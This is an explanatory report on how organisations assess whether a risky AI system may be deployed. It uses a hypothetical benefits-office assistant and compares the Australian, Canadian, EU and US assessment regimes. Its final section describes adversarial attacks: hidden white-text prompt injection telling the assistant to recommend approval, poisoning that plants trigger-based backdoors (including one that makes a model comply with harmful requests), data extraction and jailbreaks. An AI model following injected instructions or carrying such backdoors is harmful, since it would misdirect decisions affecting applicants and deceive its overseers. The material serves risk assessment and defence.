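# Deciding whether a risky AI system may be deployed, and how adversarial attacks bear on the decision

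## What a deployment assessment has to decide

An organisation carries out a deployment assessment to decide whether it may put an AI system to a particular use. AI systems make mistakes, and some of those mistakes hurt people. Better engineering makes mistakes rarer but does not eliminate them, so an organisation that waited for a harmless system would never use one. It therefore has to judge whether the system's benefits justify the remaining harm. That judgement is harder when other people have reasons to deliberately make the system fail.

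A hypothetical public benefits office receives 200,000 applications a year. It is considering an assistant, software built around a language model, that would read applicants' documents, look up their records and propose a decision for a caseworker to confirm or change. Sooner or later the assistant will misread a payslip or fetch the record of someone else with the same name. Caseworkers will usually notice, but eventually one will miss such an error, and the office will refuse a family that qualifies for help. A deployment assessment has to decide whether the office may use the assistant knowing that this will happen.

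The family's refusal does not by itself rule out deployment. Caseworkers working alone misread payslips too, and if the assistant would clear a backlog, keeping it out leaves other families waiting for money. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, says that managing the risk of a system that takes over human work requires a human baseline for comparison, though such baselines are hard to construct because AI systems do the tasks differently. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) also requires Australian government bodies to outline alternatives without AI before they rate any risk. For the benefits office, those might be more caseworkers or a shorter form. The choice of comparison can decide the result, because an assistant that looks good beside today's backlog may look poor beside a form that people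 can fill in correctly.

### Risk before and after mitigation

The office is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts an AI system into use, whether or not it built the system. One company may have built the assistant and another the language model inside it, but the office decides whether to run it on real applications. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, similarly defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity.

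An *adverse outcome* is an event in which the system's output or action leaves someone worse off or violates a right. The wrongful refusal is an example. NIST and the AI Act both define *risk* as a combination of how likely such an event is and how severe it would be, but neither specifies how to combine the two. Multiplying them, the obvious method, can mislead. Suppose, with numbers made up for this comparison only, that one application in 100 is delayed by a day and one in 10,000 is wrongly refused. Over a year that makes 2,000 delays and 20 refusals. If the office scores a delay as 1 and a refusal as 100, both products come to 0.01 per application and the two risks look the same, though few of the refused families would agree that they are. The score of 100 is also a moral judgement, which is hidden once it is multiplied into the result. It is safer to keep likelihood and severity separate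 for as long as possible.

A *mitigation* is a measure that makes an adverse outcome less likely or less severe. *Inherent risk* is the risk before the office adds new mitigations. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* defines it as the level of risk under standard operating conditions, with only existing baseline controls working. The office's ordinary passwords and access logs would count as baseline controls, while a document filter bought specially for the assistant would be a new mitigation. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the chosen mitigations are in place.

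In an assessment, inherent risk is a starting measurement, and much of it may be easy to remove, even though "inherent" in everyday English describes something that can't be removed. If the vendor ships the assistant with permission to search every record the office holds, although it only needs the applicant's record, the inherent risk includes the chance that it discloses a stranger's file. The office can remove most of that chance by narrowing one permission. Two offices could also buy identical software and report different inherent risks because one already had tighter controls on its records, so an assessor has to write down which controls count as the standard baseline.

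Residual risk is the risk that remains in the system the office would actually run. Some of it is nearly always avoidable, because the office could have bought another safeguard or checked another thousand cases by hand. The office does not need to estimate the unavoidable part, which would remain after every mitigation anyone could apply. It needs to know the residual risk and whether another affordable measure would reduce it. NIST warns against trying to eliminate all risk, because some failures cannot be eliminated and organisations that expect otherwise waste scarce resources on the wrong ones.

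### Why the decision belongs at deployment

A developer can test a language model without knowing whose records it will search. NIST notes that developers often lack information about how a customer will use a system, and that deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never saw. Laboratory measurements can also differ from what happens in operation.

Someone who assessed only the language model for the benefits office would have to guess at the setting, the users, the permissions and the attackers. The setting determines how much harm a mistake does. A misread number that would spoil a recipe can here leave someone unable to pay the rent. The users are caseworkers with a queue to get through, and the applicants they serve send blurred photographs and handwritten letters, some in a second language. The assistant can leak a neighbour's file if it has permission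 to look up records, but not if it only summarises documents. The use also attracts attackers, because a benefits office pays out money, whereas few people gain much by fooling a model on a test bench.

The assessment should start early, because once an agency has signed a contract and announced a launch date, dropping the project is expensive and the decision falls to the people who chose it. Under the Australian policy, set out in the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, agencies begin the assessment at the design stage, finish it and apply the agreed treatments before deployment, and check it again whenever the scope, usage or operation materially changes. They should also watch for changes they did not make themselves, such as a vendor's update.

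### Failures that somebody causes on purpose

An *adversarial attack* is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail, misbehave or leak information through its inputs, training data or connected tools. For example, an applicant to the benefits office could change the shading of a few dots in a scanned payslip so that the model reads an income of 1,900 as 900, while the image looks untouched to the caseworker. Another applicant could upload a letter that tells the assistant to recommend approval in white type on the white page. The caseworker would not see that line, but the model would read it and might follow it. This second attack is an example of *prompt injection*, which places instructions in content a language model reads so that the model follows them. The Digital Transformation Agency's guidance lists adversarial attacks among the factors that influence a model's accuracy, alongside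 noise and unrepresentative data. Attacks do lower accuracy, but they differ from noise such as blurred photographs, which arrive at whatever rate applicants happen to take them. An attacker looks for an input that makes the model fail, then sends it again and perhaps sells it to others. The error rate on ordinary applications therefore cannot be used as a measure of the risk of attack.

### Harming people and wronging them

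Vendors and officials sometimes want to say that a system "does not ethically harm" anyone. This claim is defensible if it means that the system *wrongs* nobody, so that no one has a justified complaint about how the office has treated them. It is false of the assistant, and of nearly any system that handles 200,000 cases a year, if it is read as a promise that nothing will go wrong. Harm and wrong often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

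The assistant misreads a smudged bank statement, and an applicant's payment arrives two days late. The office had told her that it uses the assistant, had tested it on smudged documents, and corrects the mistake as soon as she calls. The delay harms her, but whether she has been wronged is debatable, and many people would say she has not.

Suppose an office tells applicants that a caseworker decides each case, but the caseworkers confirm the AI's decisions without opening the file. The applicants have a complaint even if every decision is correct and nobody loses money. *Memo 25-21* (2025), from the Executive Office of the President, lists factors that can create risk when US federal agencies use AI. One of them, which doesn't depend on the AI making an error, is using it where affected people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible.

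The two claims also need different evidence. A single wrongful refusal disproves "nothing goes wrong", but it does not by itself disprove "nobody is wronged", and a low error rate does not prove that nobody is wronged. That depends on whom the errors affect, what the office told them, whether they can appeal, and whether the office could have prevented the harm at little expense. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* finds the same tension in the AI Act, where the word "risk" suggests a quantity but the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgement. Moral theories disagree about what makes an outcome a wrong, but an assessment that only counts errors does not address whether anybody is wronged.

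### The order of the work

Frameworks divide the job differently. For the benefits office, a workable order is this:

1. The office writes down what the assistant is for, what benefit it expects and what the alternatives are.
2. It carries out an *impact analysis*, a structured account of whom the system could affect, how badly, how likely and how reversibly, and rates the inherent risk.
3. It writes a *threat model*, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what access they have and what they can spend.
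4. It chooses mitigations.
5. It fixes *acceptance criteria*, the measurable conditions that the assistant must meet before deployment.
6. It tests the assistant under ordinary conditions. This includes *validation*, which means checking that the system serves its intended purpose acceptably in its real setting. A system can meet its specification and fail validation, if the specification left out handwritten letters.
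7. It tests the assistant against attack, by *red teaming*, in which people or programs play the attacker.
8. It estimates the residual risk, weighs it against the benefits, and asks whether going ahead would wrong anyone.
9. The *risk owner*, a named person with authority to accept the residual risk and answer for it, approves the deployment, limits it or refuses it. The basis is an *assurance case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

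Some of this order is for convenience, but the criteria and the mitigations have to be in place before the tests. An office that sees the results first will be tempted to set criteria that the system just meets. The tests have to include the mitigations because a filter against malicious documents, for example, may also block honest applicants, and only a test of the complete system will show whether it does.

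The office will probably have to repeat parts of the list. If a test fails, it has to return to the mitigations and test any new ones. It can also stop early. In *Threshold assessment outcome*, the Digital Transformation Agency gives the assessing officer three choices when any risk is rated medium or higher: complete a full assessment, reduce the system's scope or function until the rating is low, or not proceed. Reducing the scope is easy to overlook. For example, an assistant that checked applications for missing pages, but didn't look up records or propose decisions, would provide some of the benefit with much less risk.

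### Who asks for an assessment

In Australia the benefits office would fall under the government's AI policy, because the assistant would materially influence administrative decisions about individuals. The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI impact assessment tool* describes a trial of an earlier draft with 21 volunteer agencies in late 2024. The agency tells users not to treat completing the tool as authorisation for the use they propose, so the deployer still has to make the decision and take responsibility for it.

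NIST's framework is voluntary and general. It provides a vocabulary and a way of organising the work, but each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. The framework is being revised. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST notes in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023).

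US federal agencies have firmer instructions. In M-25-21, the memorandum with the list of risk factors, the Executive Office of the President presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it is a principal basis for deciding requests for critical federal benefits. A caseworker's confirmation would not take the assistant out of that category, because AI can be high-impact even with human oversight. Agencies must test such a system before deployment and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in development reviews the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk signs for it. The memorandum also covers deliberate manipulation, such as causing an AI system to misclassify an input.

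The AI Act reaches furthest, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the fields that Annex III of the Act lists | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

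The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists access to essential services among the Annex III fields. Benefits decisions fall within that field, so the first date applies to the office. Legislators attributed the change to late technical standards and slow national preparations. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

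The European Parliament and Council also allowed extra time for high-risk systems that public authorities are already using when the rules begin to apply. Providers and deployers of these systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. An EU office that started using the assistant in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk requirements applied. Applicants would face the same wrongful refusals and leaks in the meantime, so the office would still have to decide for itself whether it may use the assistant.

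## Working out who could be harmed and rating the inherent risk

An impact analysis begins with a description of the use, which must be specific enough that someone could find errors in it. "An AI tool that supports caseworkers" is too vague. The benefits office would list each task the assistant performs, from reading documents to proposing a decision. It should also state how much time a caseworker has for each file, because someone with two minutes will catch fewer mistakes than someone with twenty.

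The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian agencies to state the problem first, without mentioning AI or any other planned fix. For the office, the problem might be that applicants wait too long for a decision, which more caseworkers or a shorter form could also solve. Stating the problem as "caseworkers lack an AI assistant" would rule out those alternatives.

Alternatives also matter in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which is non-binding guidance on assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its "zero questions" are about whether to build or use a system at all. One is whether existing tools and processes would solve the problem better, given the marginal risk (the extra risk that AI brings). The office's caseworkers already misread some payslips, so only additional misreadings count against the assistant. But no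 caseworker can search every record the office holds within seconds, so the risk from such a search is almost entirely new. Another zero question is whether the organisation has the people and money to manage the risks it finds. If the use is incompatible with human rights, the analysis can stop there.

### Who belongs on the list

The list of people affected includes applicants and people who never use the system. An applicant's partner and children live on the same payment, and the assistant may fetch the record of a stranger with the same name by mistake. Some people may give up on applying when they hear that a computer will read their papers. Volunteers at advice centres will have to explain decisions without seeing how they were made, and caseworkers may take the blame for refusals that the assistant proposed. Some people on the list will gain, such as those further back in the queue.

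The Council of Europe suggests looking especially for people who face disproportionate risk, are particularly vulnerable to harm, or have little say in how the system works. At a benefits office, the same people will often fit all three descriptions. HUDERIA also uses *exposure*, the proportion of a group that a system harms. For example, the Council says that people on low incomes may be highly exposed to an AI model that allocates public benefits. An error that affects a tiny share of the national population could still affect a large share of the poorest households in one town.

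The assessors will probably overlook people unlike themselves. HUDERIA has team members consider how their own education, income and background limit what they notice. The Digital Transformation Agency similarly warns officers that they may lack the life experience to appreciate some risks of discrimination. This reflection is worth doing, but assessors can't discover through it that the local advice centre photographs every document on one old phone. They could learn that by spending an afternoon there. The Council of Europe lets assessors decide whether to consult affected people, which is a weakness if they are in a hurry.

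### Following a mistake to the person it hurts

Once the list is complete, the assessor traces how each harm could come about. Suppose an applicant photographs her payslip in bad light. The assistant reads a monthly income of 1,900 as 2,900 and proposes a refusal. The caseworker, who has seen forty correct proposals that morning, confirms the refusal, and the office sends a letter. The applicant may appeal and get her money late, or she may assume the office is right and do nothing.

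The second ending is worse and harder to detect, and an assessor who had written only "misread payslip" would have missed it. People who don't appeal are missing from the complaint figures, so an office that estimates wrongful refusals from complaints will count too few.

The same kind of misreading can also cause an overpayment. If the assistant reads 1,900 as 900, the applicant receives money she isn't entitled to and has no reason to complain. By the time the office finds the error a year later and asks for the money back, she has spent it. An analysis that treats overpayments only as a cost to the office leaves out the applicant's debt.

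Harm can also spread beyond the office. The Council of Europe asks assessors to consider cumulative effects, including what happens when a system operates alongside others with similar purposes. If the housing department and the school-meals scheme both rely on the benefits decision, the family loses three kinds of support because of one misread number. Misuse or an attack can also cause harm without any error. Attackers change how likely a harm is, so their effect needs a separate estimate.

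### Four judgements about each harm

HUDERIA describes each harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. *Scale* is a confusing word here, because it means how serious the harm is and not how many people suffer it. The number of people belongs to *scope*, together with how long the effects last. For two harms at the benefits office, an assessor's notes might look like this:

| Judgement | Wrongful refusal | Disclosure of a stranger's file |
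|---|---|---|
| Scale | Serious for a household without savings | Usually mild, but grave for someone in hiding from a violent ex-partner |
| Scope | The applicant's household, for weeks or months | One person per mistake, or very many if the fault is in the search |
| Reversibility | The office can repay the money but cannot undo an eviction | Nobody can make the recipient forget an address |
| Probability | Depends on misreadings and on how often caseworkers catch them | Depends on how the assistant matches names and which records it can open |

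The notes look untidy because both harms vary so much from person to person. The second column shows why the Council of Europe asks for a judgement on each harm for each affected group. The average harm to everyone whose file leaks would be mild, which would hide how much worse a leak is for the woman in hiding. Reversibility also varies. A salaried applicant can borrow from a relative while the office corrects its error, but a homeless applicant may have nobody to ask.

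The Council of Europe lets national authorities or the project team choose how to combine the four judgements. It mentions formulas, matrices and purely qualitative rules, and suggests that the method should account for both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many.

### What the AI Act and the ISO standard add

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will make part of this work compulsory once the rules for high-risk systems apply. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often the system will be used, the groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to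 them. The deployer must also describe how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

Under *Article 27*, the deployer must normally send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not have to wait for permission. A deployer that has already completed a data protection impact assessment may refer to it or copy in the relevant parts. The Act leaves the template to the European Commission's AI Office. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes the key elements of a model template.

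Article 27 does not require the deployer to compare the system with alternatives, and it provides no scale for rating risks. An office could comply with it and still not know whether its assistant was riskier than a shorter form. ISO/IEC 42005, the 2025 international standard on AI impact assessment, covers foreseeable uses of a system as well as intended ones and gives guidance on when to assess and what to record. Because it is guidance, an office that follows it still has to choose its own scale.

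### The Australian matrix

Australian agencies have a scale. The Digital Transformation Agency requires them to have impact assessments in place for all uses within its policy by 15 December 2026. The officer doing the assessment rates the inherent risk in eight categories:

- worse access to government services
- unfair discrimination
- stereotyping
- harm to people, organisations or the environment
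- privacy
- security risks from sensitive data
- security risks from the AI system itself
- damage to public confidence in government

For each category, the officer chooses a likelihood and a consequence and reads the rating off a matrix. The Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment* contains the matrix that agencies used in the 2024 pilot, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice* gives the percentages for each likelihood:

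| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (under 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

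Two rules make a higher overall rating more likely. The Digital Transformation Agency tells officers to choose the higher rating if they are uncertain or disagree. This is because underrating a dangerous tool may let it skip the full assessment, while overrating a harmless one only wastes some staff time. The highest rating in any category then becomes the rating for the whole use, so a use rated low in seven categories and high in one is rated high overall. This stops a good score on stereotyping from offsetting a bad one on privacy.

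If the rating is medium or high, the agency must carry out a full assessment, narrow the use so that it rates low, or not deploy the system. The Australian policy adds further duties for a high rating, including review by a governance body responsible for high-risk AI.

### Rating the benefits assistant

Before the office can use the percentages, it has to choose a unit, such as one application or a year of applications, because the choice can change the risk rating for the same assistant. In the made-up example used to compare delays and refusals, one application in 10,000 is wrongly refused. The chance for any single application is 0.01%, which is "rare", so a moderate consequence gives a low rating. But the office expects 20 such refusals in a year of 200,000 applications, and the chance of at least one is practically 100%. That is "almost certain", so the same moderate consequence gives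 a high rating.

The agency's wording favours the second reading, because it describes the likelihoods as chances of something happening "within the foreseeable future". But under that reading, a system that handles 200,000 cases and makes any trivial error at all would rate medium or worse, because the top row of the matrix has no low rating. Under the per-application reading, nearly everything is rare, and nothing could rate above medium.

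The way out is to rate a defined event over a defined period, with the number of people built in. "Someone is wrongly refused" is a poor event to rate, because it is certain to happen. "One recurring misreading leads to dozens of wrongful refusals within a year before staff notice" is much better. It also fits the agency's consequence levels, which mostly describe how widespread a problem is. With invented judgements throughout, four of the eight categories might come out like this:

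| Category | Event within a year | Likelihood | Consequence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Applicants with handwritten or second-language papers wait much longer than others | Likely | Moderate | Medium |
| Discrimination | The assistant wrongly proposes refusal noticeably more often for one ethnic group | Possible | Moderate | Medium |
| Harm to people | One recurring misreading leads to dozens of wrongful refusals before staff notice | Possible | Major | High |
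| Privacy | The assistant exposes a large part of the office's records | Unlikely | Severe | High |

The overall rating is high, and the other four categories cannot lower it.

Reasonable people could disagree about the third row. The agency describes moderate harm as "noticeable negative effects on the public", and major harm as significant public harm that causes distress and potentially lasting damage. An officer thinking of the public as a whole might call the harm from a few dozen refusals moderate, which gives a medium rating, while an officer thinking of the families would call it major. Under the rule for disagreements, the office records a high rating. It should also record the disagreement, because the risk owner will learn more from that than from the rating alone.

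The office could narrow the assistant's permission so that it opens only the applicant's own record. The worst plausible privacy event would then be the isolated exposure of a few files, which is minor, and if that were rated "unlikely", the privacy rating would fall to low. The overall rating would stay high because of the refusals. To lower it, the office would have to take away the assistant's power to propose decisions, for instance by using it only to check for missing pages. The main remaining event to rate would be the assistant wrongly telling many applicants that their forms are incomplete. If that harm is minor, it rates low when it is unlikely (a probability of up to 30%) but medium when it is possible (from 31%), and a medium rating would again require a full assessment.

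### Canada's points

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* works by adding up points. It is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete under Canada's directive on automated decision-making, which also covers systems that only support a human decision. In the version of May 2026, 65 questions about risk add up to a *raw impact score* of at most 169:

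| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, about consultation and safeguards, give a *mitigation score* of at most 77. The Secretariat deducts 15% from the raw score only if a department earns at least 80% of those points. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that.

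Suppose a department scores 45 on the risk questions, a number chosen to fall near a boundary. That is 26.6% of the maximum of 169, so the system is at Level II. To earn the deduction, the department needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, because the threshold is 80%, or 61.6 points.

| Mitigation points | Score after any deduction | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 45 | 26.6% | II |
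| 62 | 38.25 | 22.6% | I |

The 62nd point moves the system down a level, although the first 61 had no effect. The same happens for any raw score from 44 to 49. The Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review for systems at Levels II, III and IV but not at Level I, so a department could avoid outside review by documenting one more safeguard. That safeguard might be a real improvement, but it can't be worth much more than the one before it.

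The deduction also mixes inherent and residual risk in one final score, although the department can recover the raw score from its results.

A more serious problem is that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. The Australian instruction is the opposite. If unknown answers took three points off the department's 45, its score would fall to 42, or 24.9%, and it would reach Level I without any mitigation, only because it knew less about its own system. However, Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, when they should know more. They must also publish the final results, so outsiders can look for suspicious gaps.

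Adding points also allows low scores in one area to dilute high scores in another. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 30.8%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real system would be scored so unevenly, since one that can badly hurt people usually handles personal data as well. But questions about data carry slightly more weight in the total than questions about what happens to people. The Australian rule avoids this dilution because the highest category decides the rating.

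The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a workload of benefit claims are an example of a completed assessment. The department recorded a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which made the system Level I, so it needed no peer review and no notice to the people affected. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) describes repeated changes to the questions and scoring since the directive took effect in April 2019. Revision is healthy in a tool like this, but scores from different years may not be comparable.

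### The case against matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known case against matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One of his complaints is that they give very different risks the same rating. In the Australian pilot's matrix, "rare" covers both a one-in-25 chance and a one-in-a-million chance, and both rate medium if the consequence is severe. An office with money for only one safeguard could not use these ratings to tell which risk was more likely.

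Cox also showed that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the benefits office defines a moderate event as one that wrongly refuses 10 to 99 households and a major event as one that wrongly refuses 100 to 999. Fault A has a 90% chance of refusing 90 households, so it counts as likely and moderate and rates medium. Fault B has a 35% chance of refusing 100 households, so it counts as possible and major and rates high. On average, A refuses 81 households and B refuses 35, yet an office that followed the ratings would fix B first. Cox found that these errors are worst when the likelier risks tend to be less severe, and that a matrix can then do worse than chance. Many AI systems probably have risks like that, with frequent small errors and an occasional disaster.

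The upward rules also distort the result, because a single category rated too high can set the overall rating. If an officer had a 10% chance of rating each of the eight categories too high, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 57%. Agencies that repeatedly see harmless tools rated medium may stop taking that rating seriously.

People who use matrices can reply that exact numbers rarely exist before deployment. Nobody at the benefits office knows whether fault A has a probability of 90% or 60%, and a formula would only make the guess look precise. They can also say that the Australian matrix sorts uses into those that need a closer look and those that don't, which requires much less precision than ranking. This second reply holds at the sorting stage, because if both faults trigger a full assessment, rating them in the wrong order does no damage.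 The wrong order does damage later if the office reuses the ratings to decide which safeguard to buy or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For those decisions, the office should go back to the traced harms instead of using the colour ratings.

### Who does the rating

The people who rate a system often want it approved. In Australia, the officer who completes the assessment may come from the business area introducing the AI. The official accountable for the use may also serve as the assessing or approving officer, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. In Canada, a department's own answers determine whether it needs peer review, so a department that underrates its system's risk also avoids the reviewers most likely to notice the error.

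A project team can get this rating wrong in good faith. After a year of working on the assistant, the team knows how well it does on ordinary payslips but has spent little time with the advice centre's photographs, so it will choose "unlikely".

The 2024 pilot provides some evidence that rating risk is difficult. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* reports that 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as a challenging section. Participants remarked that officers "don't know what they don't know" about AI risks. In the pilot version, officers also had to take mitigations into account when rating, so they had to judge the risk and the safeguards at once. The agency concluded that this made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely. Officers using the current tool rate inherent risk instead.

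These reports of difficulty don't measure how much raters disagreed. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* counts 43 assessments of 43 uses, so no system had two ratings to compare. Only two uses were rated high. The agency offers several possible reasons why so few risky uses turned up, including caution among agencies, the short pilot, and officers unfamiliar with AI rating some uses too low. The pilot couldn't separate these explanations.

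New South Wales has tried to reduce the discretion in risk assessments. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* describes a new framework that replaces "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a more rigid process and automatically determines the level of oversight. The framework could cut the time for an evaluation from days to under half an hour. The same answers always produce the same level of oversight, but a team that is too optimistic in its answers would still get too little oversight, and half an hour is not long enough to trace many harms.

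Involving other people seems a better remedy. Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a vendor's guide, calls one person filling in every field alone "a warning sign". In just over half of the Australian pilot's survey responses, one to four people had worked on the assessment, though most of those uses were simple. The US federal rule goes further by requiring a reviewer who had no part in developing the system and so has less to lose from a high rating. The benefits office could cheaply have a caseworker, a security specialist and someone from an advice centre rate the same events separately before discussing them. Wide differences between their ratings would show the office which events to investigate.

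### Whether the ratings predict harm

A risk rating is a forecast, so it should be possible to check whether systems rated high go on to cause more harm than systems rated low. Neither the Australian pilot reports nor the Canadian guidance on the questionnaire offers evidence on this. The pilot was unlikely to produce any because it lasted only three months, most of the uses were still exploratory, and the Digital Transformation Agency studied how agencies completed the assessments rather than whether the assessments were correct.

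There is better evidence that the exercise changes what people notice. In 65% of the 23 survey responses, agencies reported that the assessment had helped them identify risks their existing processes would have missed. About four in ten said completing it led to changes in the project. The participants were volunteers giving their own opinions, and nobody checked whether the additional risks were real. Still, an office could benefit from tracing the harms a system might cause even if the final "medium" or "high" rating were worth very little. This is probably the strongest reply to the criticisms of scoring.

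Checking the forecasts would be difficult even with years of records. An office that rates a system's inherent risk as high will add safeguards before using it. If the safeguards work, the high-risk systems may cause no more harm than the others, and the ratings will look useless because people acted on them. Suppose the benefits office rates "dozens of wrongful refusals from one misreading" as possible, meaning a probability of 31% to 60% a year, then adds extra checks and sees no such event in five years. If the original probability had still applied and the years were independent, the chance of seeing no event would have been between 1% and 16%. The office would have good grounds to think that the yearly risk was now lower than its original rating, but it could not tell from that record whether the checks had lowered the risk or the rating had been too high from the start.

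## How adversarial attacks change the estimate of risk

The benefits office could learn something about its assistant's ordinary mistakes from five years without a wave of wrongful refusals. It would learn much less about the risk of attack from five years without one, because perhaps nobody had tried, or nobody had found a method worth using. That could change within a week of someone posting a working method online. Ordinary mistakes depend mostly on the assistant and the documents it reads, but attacks also depend on what other people want and how much money and effort an attempt takes, so the office has to estimate those too.

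### What the attacker touches

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) presents NIST's classification of attacks, which sorts them by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge of the system. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong results or make it reveal private information. For generative AI, which produces text or images, the classification adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets round the developer's restrictions. An office with one system to assess may find it easier to start with what each attacker needs access to.

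The altered payslip, on which the assistant reads an income of 1,900 as 900, is an *evasion attack*, in which the attacker changes only the input. An image reaches a model as a long list of numbers, and the model's answer depends on all of them, including differences too small for a person to see. The attacker shifts many of these numbers slightly, in whichever direction makes the wrong answer more likely. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered stop signs that AI systems classified as speed-limit signs. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and can calculate which changes to make. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and has to find effective changes by submitting documents and observing the results. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the access that ordinary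 users have.

In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. This can create a *backdoor*, which leaves the model behaving normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The attacker has to reach the system twice, once during training to plant the backdoor and again during use to supply the trigger. An applicant might manage both if the vendor retrained the assistant on the office's old case files, since everyone who had ever sent the office a document would have contributed to the training data.

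An attacker may only have to ask questions to extract private data. Models memorise some of the text they learn from, and the right prompts can make them reproduce it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a review of AI incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an investigation in which ChatGPT leaked phone numbers, email addresses and home addresses from its training data. A related attack, *membership inference*, reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is itself sensitive if the data came from a benefits office. The assistant's bigger weakness is probably its connection to live records, which it can disclose even if it never trained on any case files.

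A *jailbreak* is a request worded so that the model breaks its own rules. Some writers, including Hoffmann, count jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, but different people can carry out the two attacks. A jailbreaker has to type to the model directly. Only caseworkers can do that at the benefits office, so the jailbreaker would be an insider, such as a caseworker who gets the assistant to open a former partner's file. For prompt injection, an attacker only needs to write something the assistant will read, and could put it in one of the 200,000 applications the office receives each year.

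### How few documents can poison a model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Earlier research had made this assumption, which made larger models seem harder to poison, because even a small percentage of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

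Researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. If the poisoning worked, the trained model would produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs that varied the amount of clean data.

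One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to poison 0.1%, which would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. One patient person could publish 250 web pages, but hardly anyone could plant 155,000 documents unnoticed.

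The experiment does not show that 250 web pages could make the assistant approve fraudulent claims. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but that also makes it easy for a deployer to notice. In a second experiment, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A third experiment came closer to a dangerous attack. The team poisoned the *fine-tuning* data, the smaller set of examples that developers use to shape a model's behaviour after its main training. The model then complied with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But an attacker would need a way to alter the fine-tuning data, and researchers know less about how feasible that is than about planting text on the public web.

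A backdoored assistant could pass every accuracy test. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, concludes that nobody can test a system against all possible triggers. A clean test result is therefore almost no evidence that an assistant is free of backdoors, and the office has to ask where its vendor's data came from.

### Why prompt injection is likely to last

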